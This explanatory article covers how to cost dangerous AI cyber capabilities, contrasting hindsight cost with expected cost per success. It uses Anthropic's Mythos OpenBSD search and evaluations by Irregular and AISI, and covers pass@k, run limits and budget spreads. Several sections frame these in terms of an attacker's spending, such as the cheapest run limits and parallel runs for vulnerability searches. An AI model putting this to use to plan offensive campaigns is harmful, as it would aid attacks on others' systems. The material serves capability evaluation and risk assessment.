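# Expected cost and hindsight cost in reports of dangerous AI capabilities

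## One search, several costs: the OpenBSD example

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run these evaluations, and companies use the results to decide who may use a model and with what safeguards. Some reports also state what a successful attack or discovery cost. This figure matters because far more people can afford a capability that costs $50 to use than one that costs $2 million, but it is easy to misread because a model may fail many times for each success. The *hindsight cost*, which covers only the successful attempt, can then be hundreds of times smaller than the *expected cost per success*, which is the average spending needed to get one success, including failures.

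In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an account of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that includes both kinds of figure. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that often runs firewalls and routers. The model made about a thousand attempts, at a total cost of under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings besides the most serious one, a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The attempt that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would succeed.

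Both amounts are correct. The discovery would have cost under $50 for someone who already knew which attempt to make, but Anthropic did not know and spent up to $20,000.

### How the search worked

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits (working attacks that take advantage of a flaw) as one of the main reasons Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023 and built harder tests as models improved, assessed the same model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By 2026 Mythos Preview was close to the top score on most of Anthropic's own benchmarks, and on older problems nobody could be sure that it was not remembering a published solution. Anthropic therefore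 set it to look for undiscovered flaws in real software.

A *run* is one attempt by a model at a task, from the first prompt until the model succeeds, gives up or reaches a set limit. A *campaign* is all the runs in one search, successful or not. The OpenBSD campaign had about a thousand runs.

The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts it repeatedly and starts its runs. Anthropic's simple scaffold opened a sealed-off computing environment containing the program and its source code, gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", and left it to work. In a typical run, the model read code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration attached.

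The way the scaffold assigned files to runs matters a good deal for the costs. Before the search, the model rated every file in the project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. The scaffold then gave each run a different file to focus on, starting with the highest-rated files. Anthropic did this partly to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

Providers charge for a model's work by the *token*, a chunk of text about as long as a short word. The model catalogue LLM Reference lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, $50 pays for two million input tokens, 400,000 output tokens, or a mixture. The average OpenBSD run cost under $20, so the winning run may have been longer than most. Anthropic gave the $50 and $20 figures only as upper limits, so the exact ratio can't be calculated.

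A search also needs a *verifier*, which decides whether a run has succeeded. In capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles that AISI included in its tests, the verifier is a hidden piece of text, and a model that produces the text has solved the puzzle. For memory errors, Anthropic could use a crash detector, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues regard this as close to perfect. They had earlier sent the makers of Firefox 112 flaws found by an older model, and all of them proved genuine.

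A crash detector can establish that a flaw is real but not that it is important, so Anthropic had a fresh copy of the model judge whether each report was "real and interesting", and human reviewers then checked the most severe cases. It is not clear whether the "several dozen" OpenBSD findings were counted before or after this filtering. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie make a related complaint about the whole announcement, that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. Any cost per finding is therefore uncertain too.

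Given a verifier and a goal, the *success rate* is the share of runs that reach the goal. The campaign's success rate was one in a thousand if the goal is a flaw as serious as the OpenBSD crash. It was a few percent if any finding counts, assuming that most findings came from separate runs.

### What counts as a success

The same choice of goal changes the estimated expected cost per success, which is the cost of all the runs divided by the number of successes. The OpenBSD campaign had either one success or several dozen, depending on what counts as a success.

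| What is being priced | Spending included | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winning run, picked out afterwards | That run only | 1 | Under $50 |
| A finding of any kind | The whole campaign | Several dozen | Some hundreds of dollars |
| A flaw as serious as the crash | The whole campaign | 1 | Up to $20,000 |

The middle row is imprecise because "several dozen" is a vague count. The average would be at most about $540 per finding with three dozen lesser findings plus the crash flaw, and at most about $235 with seven dozen plus the flaw.

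Anthropic spent under $20,000 in total, which covered the crash flaw and all the other findings, so adding the table's two rows together counts the same spending twice. A reader who did so might budget $20,000 for a serious flaw and about $400 for each of fifty minor ones, for a total of about $40,000, twice what Anthropic spent. Accountants face the same problem with sheep, because the same feed produces both wool and meat. There are several conventions for splitting the feed bill, but no calculation gives the true feed cost of the wool.

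Which convention makes sense depends on what someone wants from the search. A developer who wants to repair OpenBSD can use every finding, so the average cost per finding is a reasonable measure of value for money. Someone who wants to crash other people's machines needs only the crash flaw but must pay for the whole search to get it. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, takes this second approach and assigns "computing time worth $20,000" to the single flaw. That is a fair upper limit, but it values the other findings at nothing, and they may be useful even to an attacker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that two companies with early access, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw the model combine several low-severity flaws into one high-severity attack.

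Sources also disagree about how serious the crash flaw was. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could crash machines repeatedly and perhaps bring down a company's network. OpenBSD (2026) issued the repair on 25 March, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, with a notice that certain invalid network packets "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system. Plura notes that the developers filed the repair as a "reliability fix" and doubts that anyone ever suffered such a crash in practice. LLM Reference lists the flaw as one that lets an attacker run programs on the machine, which would be far worse than a crash and does not match Anthropic's description.

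If success means taking control of an OpenBSD machine, the $20,000 campaign had no reported successes, so its cost per success is undefined.

Another weakness of the bar in the table's last row is that Anthropic set it after the search. Every search that finds anything has a most serious finding, and a bar set at exactly that level of seriousness will yield one success, or close to it, however good or bad the model is.

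Anthropic gave fewer figures for its second example, FFmpeg, a video and audio library that nearly every major video service relies on. Carlini and colleagues searched it in several hundred runs, at a total cost of roughly $10,000. The model found a 16-year-old flaw that earlier testing had missed, along with several others that Anthropic calls important. The old flaw was not critical, and Anthropic thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Anthropic gave neither the price of the winning run nor a full count of the findings, so readers can't calculate a hindsight cost or an expected cost per success. They can only estimate an average cost per run, which is about $14 to $33 if "several hundred" means between 300 and 700, similar to the figure for OpenBSD. The smaller total mostly reflects how long Anthropic chose to keep looking, so it doesn't show that flaws in FFmpeg are half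 as expensive to find as those in OpenBSD.

A later campaign by OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, reports 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, each of which could give an ordinary user greater powers than they should have. The campaign cost $1.2 million at the rates developers pay to use a model. OpenAI calls it "one run", but it had separate stages for discovering, checking and patching. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the average at roughly $1,280 per flaw. All the counted successes are of one kind, and there are enough of them for a meaningful average. But this average isn't directly comparable with the few hundred dollars per finding for OpenBSD, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's model was three times cheaper. The Linux figure covers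 flaws for which OpenAI's system had built working attacks, and it includes the cost of writing repairs, which an attacker would skip, while the OpenBSD average covers findings of any kind.

### What one campaign cannot reveal

A simple but possibly misleading model treats the OpenBSD search as a thousand independent runs, each with the same chance of success. Since one run succeeded, that chance is about 0.1% under this model, and another thousand runs should find, on average, one more equally serious flaw.

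The scaffold sent each run to a different file, so the runs were not repeated attempts at the same problem. Many of the files may have had no serious flaw to find. In a capture-the-flag challenge, someone has planted a solution, so a run that fails has missed it. Nobody knows how many serious flaws OpenBSD contains or which files they are in, so a run that found nothing may have missed a flaw or may have correctly found none in a sound file. The one-in-a-thousand figure therefore depends on both the model's skill and the quality of OpenBSD's code.

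Nor does the winning run disclose how good the odds were on its own file. Write p for the probability that a single run on that file finds the crash flaw. One success shows that p is above zero and not much more. Suppose that p were 0.9. Anyone repeating the whole campaign would find the flaw nine times out of ten, at an average of about $22,000 per discovery, and anyone who knew the right file could find it for about $56. Now suppose that p were 0.01. Anthropic would have been lucky, and repeating the whole campaign until it found this particular flaw would take about $2 million on average. Even with the right file in hand, the average would be about $5,000. (These sums treat Anthropic's upper limits as the actual costs and assume that a failed run on the file costs as much as the successful one. A repeat might also find some other flaw just as serious, which would lower the cost for anyone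 who was not particular.)

Anthropic picked the file after the search, because the run on it had succeeded. If a hundred of the files each contained a flaw that the model had a 1% chance of spotting, we would expect about one success among them. So although a single success is ninety times as likely if p is 0.9 as if p is 0.01, that ratio would be a good guide only if someone had picked the file before the search.

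The order of the search is also a problem. The scaffold began with the files that looked most promising, and Carlini and colleagues do not report where the file containing the crash flaw ranked. If it ranked near the top, the campaign had spent only a small part of its $20,000 when it found the flaw, and most of the remaining money went on an unsuccessful search for something better. The ranking also makes it risky to extrapolate from the average. A further thousand runs would have to go to files the model had rated lower or files it had already searched, and there is no particular reason to think a second $20,000 would buy as much as the first.

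Other companies have since tried to reproduce Anthropic's discoveries, with mixed results. According to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle replicated many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a less successful attempt by Semgrep, which makes code-scanning products. Semgrep directed several other models to the file that contained the OpenBSD flaw, and none of them found it over multiple trials. Even when the researchers named the exact function to examine, the models mostly failed. This is some evidence that the flaw was hard to see, and that knowing where to look would not have been enough for a weaker model. The test doesn't show how often Mythos Preview itself would find the flaw again. Anthropic could have estimated p fairly well with a hundred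 fresh runs of that model on the old version of the file, which would have cost less than $5,000 at the price of the winning run, but Carlini and colleagues don't report doing this.

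## Expected cost per success and the limit on each run

The expected cost per success is the average cost of a run divided by the estimate of p. If a model completes a task in 1% of its runs and each run costs $1, a person who keeps trying will spend $100 on average to get one success. This example comes from *When Success Rates Mislead* by Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular wants evaluators to publish the expected cost per success alongside the success rate.

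### Deriving the formula

Let c be the average cost of a run, counting both successes and failures. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier runs, and let N be the average number of runs needed to get one success. The searcher always makes a first run. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the searcher then needs another N runs on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. Since each run costs c on average, a success costs c/p on average.

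It helps to separate the successful run from the failures. A search that stops at its first success contains one successful run and, on average, (1 − p)/p failed ones. If a successful run costs s on average and a failed run costs f, then:

expected cost per success = s + f × (1 − p)/p

The expected cost per success is c/p, where p is the probability that a run succeeds and c is the average cost of a run. If successful runs cost s on average and failed runs cost f, then c = ps + (1 − p)f. The hindsight cost is s alone, which is too low by a factor of (1/p)(c/s). Here 1/p is the average number of runs per success, and c/s is the cost of an average run relative to a successful one.

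For the serious flaw in OpenBSD, 1/p was about 1,000. Anthropic's upper limits on cost were $50 for the successful run and $20 for an average one. If those were the actual costs, c/s was 0.4, and the expected cost per success was about 400 times the hindsight cost rather than 1,000 times. In Irregular's data c/s is above one, so the expected cost per success is more than 1/p times the hindsight cost.

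### Irregular's two challenges

Irregular published figures for a leading model on two of its tests. The model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme in one and spread through a network using a publicly known flaw in the other. The last two rows of the table come from applying the formula above to these figures.

| | Cryptography challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
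| Average cost of a run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Average cost of a failed run | $3.83 | $41.61 |
| Failed runs per success | 58 | 23 |

A success in the cryptography challenge takes about 58 failed runs, which cost $221 in total, and one successful run, which costs $2.87. The hindsight cost is therefore too low by a factor of about 78. In the network challenge, the failed runs cost about $959 and the successful run $7.15, so the hindsight cost is too low by a factor of about 135. The factor is larger in the network challenge, even though the model succeeded more than twice as often, because a failed run cost nearly six times as much as a successful one.

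Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as "practically solved" when the cost of succeeding is manageable, even if the chance of success is slim. That is reasonable for someone who can retry freely and can tell when a run has worked, but many real attackers can't do both. Irregular also doesn't state how many runs the percentages are based on, so a rate of 2% or 4% could come from one or two successes.

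The company has since used the metric to compare successive OpenAI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than GPT-5.4 on one of the company's test suites, at a lower cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts the next model's average cost per success at about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

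### Why failed runs often cost more

A run stops when it succeeds, but a failing run continues until the model gives up or reaches the run limit, which is how Irregular explains the low cost of its successful runs. The limit can therefore largely determine the cost of a failed run. Irregular allowed 100 steps per run in the cryptography challenge and 1,000 in the network challenge, where a failed run cost about eleven times as much.

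Late steps can also cost more than early ones, because some scaffolds send the model the entire history of the run each time it acts. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), a study of a model controlling a robot, for example, failed runs involved about twice as many calls to the model as successful runs (55.9 against 27.4) but used about three times as many tokens (5.45 million against 1.84 million).

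*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares ways of connecting models to software tools, found a similar gap. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510. The paper's cost figures are hindsight costs because they include only completed runs. It reports failed runs separately, on the grounds that an average over failures and successes describes neither. That is a fair objection to quoting c alone, but it doesn't apply to c/p, which divides the total cost of all runs by the number of successes.

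Task difficulty accounts for part of the gap in studies that pool many tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the failed runs of coding agents (models that use tools to do programming tasks) were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful runs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failures were 14% to 112% longer for every agent it covered, but also that runs on hard tasks are longer whether or not the agent succeeds. Since agents fail more often on hard tasks, their failures would be longer on average even if success and failure took equally long on any given task. When different agents attempted the same task, the successful ones took more steps on 263 of 416 tasks. Failed runs can be short because an agent can give up early or quickly submit a wrong answer.

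So c/s is not necessarily above one for a particular target. Irregular's figures are more informative here than the pooled ones because each pair describes one model on one challenge.

### The cheapest model or human for each problem

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) reached the same formula from economics in *Cost-of-Pass*. Economists who study production look for the lowest cost at which any available producer can make a product, and Erol and colleagues treat a correct answer as the product. Their *cost-of-pass* is a model's expected cost for one attempt at a problem, divided by the probability that the attempt is correct. It is infinite if the model never solves the problem.

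For each problem, they then pick the cheapest option among the available models and a human expert. They assume that the expert is always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is the pay for the time the problem takes. They call the lowest cost the *frontier cost-of-pass* and average it over all the problems in a test.

The order of these steps matters. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered 77% of questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at about two cents per attempt. Dividing two cents by 0.77 gives less than three cents per correct answer. But when the only options were o3-mini and a human expert, the frontier cost-of-pass was $2.03 per problem. Almost all of that must be the expert's pay for the problems that o3-mini never solved. A model that solves every problem three times in four has the same success rate over a whole test as one that always solves three-quarters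 of the problems and never solves the rest, but only the first can finish the test by retrying.

As new models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost-of-pass halved about every 2.6 months for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and about every 7.1 months for the AIME. The fitted curves level off, so these halving times describe only the part of the cost that was still falling. The models are old now and the tasks are mathematical, so the rates may not apply to cyberattacks. The idea of a frontier still applies, because an attacker can use whichever model is cheapest for the job. The expected cost per success of one tested model is therefore only an upper estimate of the cost of the cheapest route, at least for an attacker whose scaffold is as good as the evaluator's.

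### When the formula misleads

The formula c/p holds when runs are independent and have the same chance of success, the target starts every run in the same state, and a verifier reliably recognises success. Real searches can violate all of these conditions.

The chance of success often differs between tasks. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) imagines a set of tasks of which half are easy, with a success probability of 0.9, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.1. One attempt at each task completes half of them, at a cost of 2c per completion. A second attempt at the failures raises completions to 59% and spending to 1.5c per task, or about 2.5c per completion. The extra completions cost about 5.6c each, because 90% of the tasks retried are hard. If every task had a success probability of 0.5, the cost would stay at 2c per completion however many retries were allowed.

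Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks. With one attempt per task, the agent completed 59.7% of them at $0.70 per completion. With up to four attempts, it completed 70.0% at $1.32 per completion, but each completion added by the fourth attempt cost about $10.14. Someone who divides the average cost of a run by a pooled success rate can badly underestimate the cost of succeeding on a single hard target. The pooled figure is still right for someone who makes one attempt at each of many targets and doesn't care which ones succeed.

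Huang's retries use no information from earlier failures. If the model or its operator learns from failed runs, p rises as the search goes on and the formula overstates the cost. The formula understates the cost when runs share a weakness, because later runs may then repeat the first run's mistake.

Whether the target resets depends on where it is. Anthropic searched OpenBSD in its own sealed-off environments, so a failed run didn't reduce the next run's chance of success. On a live network, as Irregular points out, a failed attempt may alert the defenders or permanently close the path of attack. Suppose each failed run in the cryptography challenge had a chance q of closing the path. An attacker would eventually succeed with probability p/(p + (1 − p)q). If q were 10%, that would be about 15%, and the attacker would spend about $33 on average before either succeeding or finding the path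 closed. The average spending divided by the chance of success is still $224, so the formula still holds for an attacker who can move on to other targets of the same kind. But an attacker who needs this particular target can't use it to set a budget, because about 85% of such attackers would fail however much money they had.

Erol and colleagues constructed a cautionary case that shows most clearly why the verifier matters. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options is right a quarter of the time, so its cost-of-pass is only four times the price of a guess. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, a small model set up to guess had a cost-of-pass of about two hundredths of a cent, while the best real model, with a human expert to fall back on, cost $8.07 per problem. The guesses are nearly worthless, since only someone with the answer key can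 tell which are right. More generally, a capability looks cheaper than it is if the verifier accepts false successes, and more expensive if it misses real ones.

### Choosing the run limit

The evaluator partly determines both c and p by choosing when to stop a run. Let T be the amount that a run would have to spend in order to succeed, and let T be infinite for a run that would never succeed. With a run limit of t, a run costs T or t, whichever is smaller, and it succeeds only if T is no greater than t. (A model that gives up early costs less than this.) The formula then becomes:

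expected cost per success at limit t = average of min(T, t) ÷ probability that T ≤ t

Raising the spending limit on each run can let more runs succeed, but it also increases the money spent on runs that never will. Suppose that out of 100 runs, one would succeed after spending $5, nine after $10, five after $20 and one after $50, while the other 84 would never succeed.

| Run limit | Successes | Total spending | Average successful run | Expected cost per success |
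|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $500 | $5.00 | $500 |
| $10 | 10 | $995 | $9.50 | $99.50 |
| $20 | 15 | $1,895 | $13.00 | $126 |
| $50 | 16 | $4,445 | $15.31 | $278 |
| $100 | 16 | $8,645 | $15.31 | $540 |

Of these limits, $10 gives the lowest expected cost per success, at $99.50. Raising the limit to $20 adds five successes for an extra $900, or $180 each, so that money would be better spent on new runs with the $10 limit. A run is worth continuing only while the next dollar spent on it is more likely to produce a success than a dollar spent on new runs. The hindsight cost doesn't show that a limit is wasteful. It is $15.31 whether the limit is $50 or $100, although the expected cost per success nearly doubles.

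Irregular's network challenge may have been a case of this kind. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average and failed ones $41.61. If no successful run cost more than $10, a $10 limit would have kept every success and cut the expected cost per success from $965 to at most about $238. If a few expensive successes raised the average, the saving would be smaller. We would need the cost of each run to know which was true.

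Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out the theory in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993), for programs that always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time to find it. They proved that if the probability distribution of that time is known, no strategy has a lower expected time than restarting the program at one fixed limit, chosen to minimise the expression above. For some programs the best limit is infinite, which means never restarting. For an unknown distribution, they gave a schedule of limits that begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8. Its expected time exceeds the best possible by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best time.

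An evaluator who has finished a thousand runs can look back and find the run limit that would have made successes cheapest, but an attacker facing a new target does not know that limit. The lowest point on the curve is therefore partly a hindsight figure, even though it includes the cost of failed runs.

No fixed limit is safe for every task. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) illustrates this for a fixed total budget. If every run would succeed one step after the limit, restarting at the limit wastes the entire budget, while a single uninterrupted run succeeds. Restarting is better if a run either succeeds by the limit or never does. Before the limit, unsuccessful runs of the two kinds can look the same. When the paper compared restarting with continuing on a selection of programming problems, restarts appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 percentage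 points, a gain that came from a single failed run, and lowered another model's by 42.29 points.

Researchers sometimes set the limit too low. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a study of programming tasks from August 2026, began with a limit of 60 turns per run (a turn is one step by the model), and 112 runs reached it. When the researchers repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 succeeded. The lower limit had also distorted a comparison the study set out to make, because models given sparse instructions needed more turns and so reached the limit more often.

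### The AISI and Irregular experiment

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports a joint experiment with Irregular on the effect of the run limit. Each organisation ran a subset of its private cyber tests on leading models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far above the usual limits. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave them a tool that condensed the history of a long run, and Irregular did something similar.

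Success rates kept rising as the token limits grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no success on those tasks, and so could not have calculated a cost per success for them.

The long runs were not very expensive. At AISI's limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to up to $20 for medium and most hard ones. A few hard challenges averaged close to $100. If each run costs $10 and 1% of runs succeed, the expected cost per success is $1,000.

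Both organisations also plotted cost per success against the run limit for some of their difficult challenges. The curves fell and then rose, as the theory predicts. AISI attributes the rise to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error, pursued a fruitless approach or met a problem it can't solve however long it runs. One set of long runs is enough to estimate the cost per success at every shorter limit, because a run that succeeds after 30 million tokens would have failed at any lower limit. This assumes that the model doesn't behave differently when given a lower limit.

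AISI cautions that the samples were large enough to show the effect of larger limits but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that more runs could shift the curves. The position of the lowest point is especially uncertain, since chance results in a few runs can move it. The experiment also couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and it covered only cyber tasks.

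Raising the token limit can increase both the success rate and the expected number of tokens per success. AISI found that each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each doubling also doubles the tokens used by a run that never succeeds, so beyond some point a higher limit means more tokens per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of runs with a limit of 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every failed run uses its full allowance, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the lower limit and between 117 million and 167 million at the higher one. The success rate is then six times as high, but each success takes around three or four times as many tokens.

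Long runs are therefore the right way to find out whether a model can do something at all, but they may be the wrong way to estimate what an attacker would pay. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) objects to the common practice of measuring peak ability under generous budgets and compares security agents at fixed levels of cost instead. Irregular suggests tying the cutoff to the resources of the attackers in question, which makes sense for the budget of a whole campaign but not for a single run. In the invented example above, an attacker with $1,000 would do far better with a hundred $10 runs than with one $1,000 run.

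Short runs can replace long ones only if they have some chance of success on the same task. The 8% of AISI's tasks that no model solved within 10 million tokens may be impossible for short runs, or short runs may solve them so rarely that AISI saw no example. The problem is worse for long attacks with many stages, because a fresh run has to start again from the first stage and loses the progress already made. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau.

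### One long run or ten short ones

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by researchers at AISI and two universities, tested how far these results extend beyond cybersecurity. It examined up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including 71 capture-the-flag challenges. The success rates of all ten models tested on those challenges were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens per run.

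However, "still rising" is a weak condition here. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as rising if the success rate rises by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. A curve can easily meet that standard while the cost per success climbs steeply. The result therefore shows that the tests had not reached the limit of the models' abilities, but not whether longer runs would be good value.

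The benefit of a higher limit varied greatly between subjects. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points to the success rate. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling the usual limit of about 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points, so almost all the extra tokens used by failing runs there are wasted.

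McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether it is better to spend a fixed budget on one long run or split it equally among ten short ones. They compared the chance that the long run succeeds with the chance that at least one of the ten short runs does (pass@10). At the largest budgets, ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks they compared. Splitting the budget raised the chance of success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro.

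Splitting the budget helped only when each short run had enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, it began to help at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro it did so only at 23 million or more. Newer models also gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. FrontierMath had only twelve problems in this study, though, so a single problem could noticeably change the result. The comparison supports the general theory of restarts, but it did not include the cyber tests, so it doesn't show which limit makes a cyberattack cheapest.

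The study also used only one simple scaffold, and a better one might make long runs more productive. The cyber tests had five runs per task, which is too few to detect rare successes. At the 1.7% success rate of Irregular's cryptography challenge, all five runs would fail about 92% of the time.

Newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, which means a higher p in the formula. Reductions in the number of tokens used per task were less consistent. A higher p narrows the gap between hindsight cost and expected cost, because there are fewer failures to pay for.

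AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, so its cost per success is undefined. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Since there were no failed runs to include, each model's estimated expected cost per success equals the average cost of its successful runs.

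## The chance of success in k runs and the spread of total spending

The expected cost per success is an average, and a single search may cost far more or far less. Someone with money for only ten runs mainly needs to know how likely ten runs are to produce a success. That probability is pass@k, where k is the number of runs. A single run fails with probability 1 − p. If runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

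pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, if p is 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 10% in one run, 65% in ten runs, and 99.5% in fifty.

### Estimating pass@k from a set of runs

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from the runs they have made. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues measured pass@k by generating k programs for each problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests, but results from this method depend heavily on luck. The standard method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem, for values of k up to 100, and calculated how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one.

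Suppose that s out of n runs succeeded. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Of these selections, C(n − s, k) contain only failures, so the estimate is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If 2 out of 100 runs succeeded and k is 10, a random selection of ten runs leaves out the first success with probability 90/100 and, given that, leaves out the second with probability 89/99. It leaves out both about 81% of the time, so the estimated pass@10 is about 19%.

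This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k is simpler and gives 18.3% in this example, but it underestimates pass@k on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The bias is small when n is much larger than k. But with only ten runs, k = 10 and a true p of 0.1, the simpler method gives 49% on average, when the right answer is 65%.

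The unbiased estimator also has a weakness when k is close to n. At k = n, it gives 100% if any run succeeded and 0% if none did.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the successful run. An improved version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems with a hundred tries at each. When Chen and colleagues submitted one program per problem, choosing the one with the highest average probability under the model without running the tests, they solved only 44.5%.

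### Why pass@k is not a cost

Pass@k doesn't include the price of a run, and a searcher may not pay for exactly k runs. If p is again 0.1 and each run costs c, a searcher who stops at the first success pays 10c per success on average. A searcher who always pays for batches of ten runs spends about 15c per successful batch, because 65% of the batches contain a success.

The extra 5c pays for runs made after the search has succeeded. A batch of ten contains one success on average, but 35% of batches contain none, and some contain two or three, which is no more useful than one to someone who needs only one.

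A limit of ten runs doesn't itself cause this waste, because it reduces average spending and the chance of success in the same proportion. A searcher who stops at the first success or after ten failures spends 6.5c on average and succeeds 65% of the time, which is again 10c per success.

### The spread around the average

The pass@k formula can also be turned round to find a budget. To have a probability a of at least one success, a searcher needs ln(1 − a) ÷ ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up. For p = 0.01, where a success takes 100 runs on average, the formula gives these budgets:

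| Chance of at least one success | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69 |
| 90% | 230 |
| 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 459 |

Searches take 100 runs on average, and about 63% succeed within that number. But 5% take 300 or more, and about one in 150 takes more than 500. These long searches raise the average well above the median of 69 runs.

Someone who budgets exactly the expected cost per success will therefore fail about 37% of the time. When each run has only a small chance of success, a 50% chance of at least one success requires a budget of about 0.7 times the expected cost, a 90% chance 2.3 times and a 95% chance three times. In Irregular's cryptography challenge, where the expected cost per success was $224, a 50% chance would require about $157 and a 95% chance about $670.

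Failures do not bring a success any closer. If p really is 0.01, a searcher who has already paid for 100 failed runs still needs another 100 on average. (In practice p is uncertain, and a long series of failures is a reason to think it is lower than the searcher had hoped.)

The spread matters much less to someone who makes many searches. At p = 0.01, a single search takes 100 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 99.5. A hundred such searches take 10,000 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, or 10% of the average. The expected cost per success is therefore a good estimate of what an organisation will spend per target when it attacks hundreds of similar ones, but an attacker with only one target may spend far more or far less.

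### Money and waiting time

A searcher can make many runs at the same time. The costs of these runs still add up, but the waiting times don't. Suppose that p is 0.01, each run takes an hour, and the searcher starts runs in batches, lets every run in a batch finish, and stops after the first batch that contains a success:

| Runs started at once | Average wait | Average number of runs paid for |
|---|---|---|
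| 1 | 100 hours | 100 |
| 10 | 10.5 hours | 105 |
| 100 | 1.6 hours | 158 |
| 300 | 1.05 hours | 315 |

Doing ten runs at once cuts the wait by about 90% and adds only 5% to the bill. Cutting the wait to little more than an hour roughly triples the bill, because the searcher has to pay for hundreds of runs before learning whether any succeeded.

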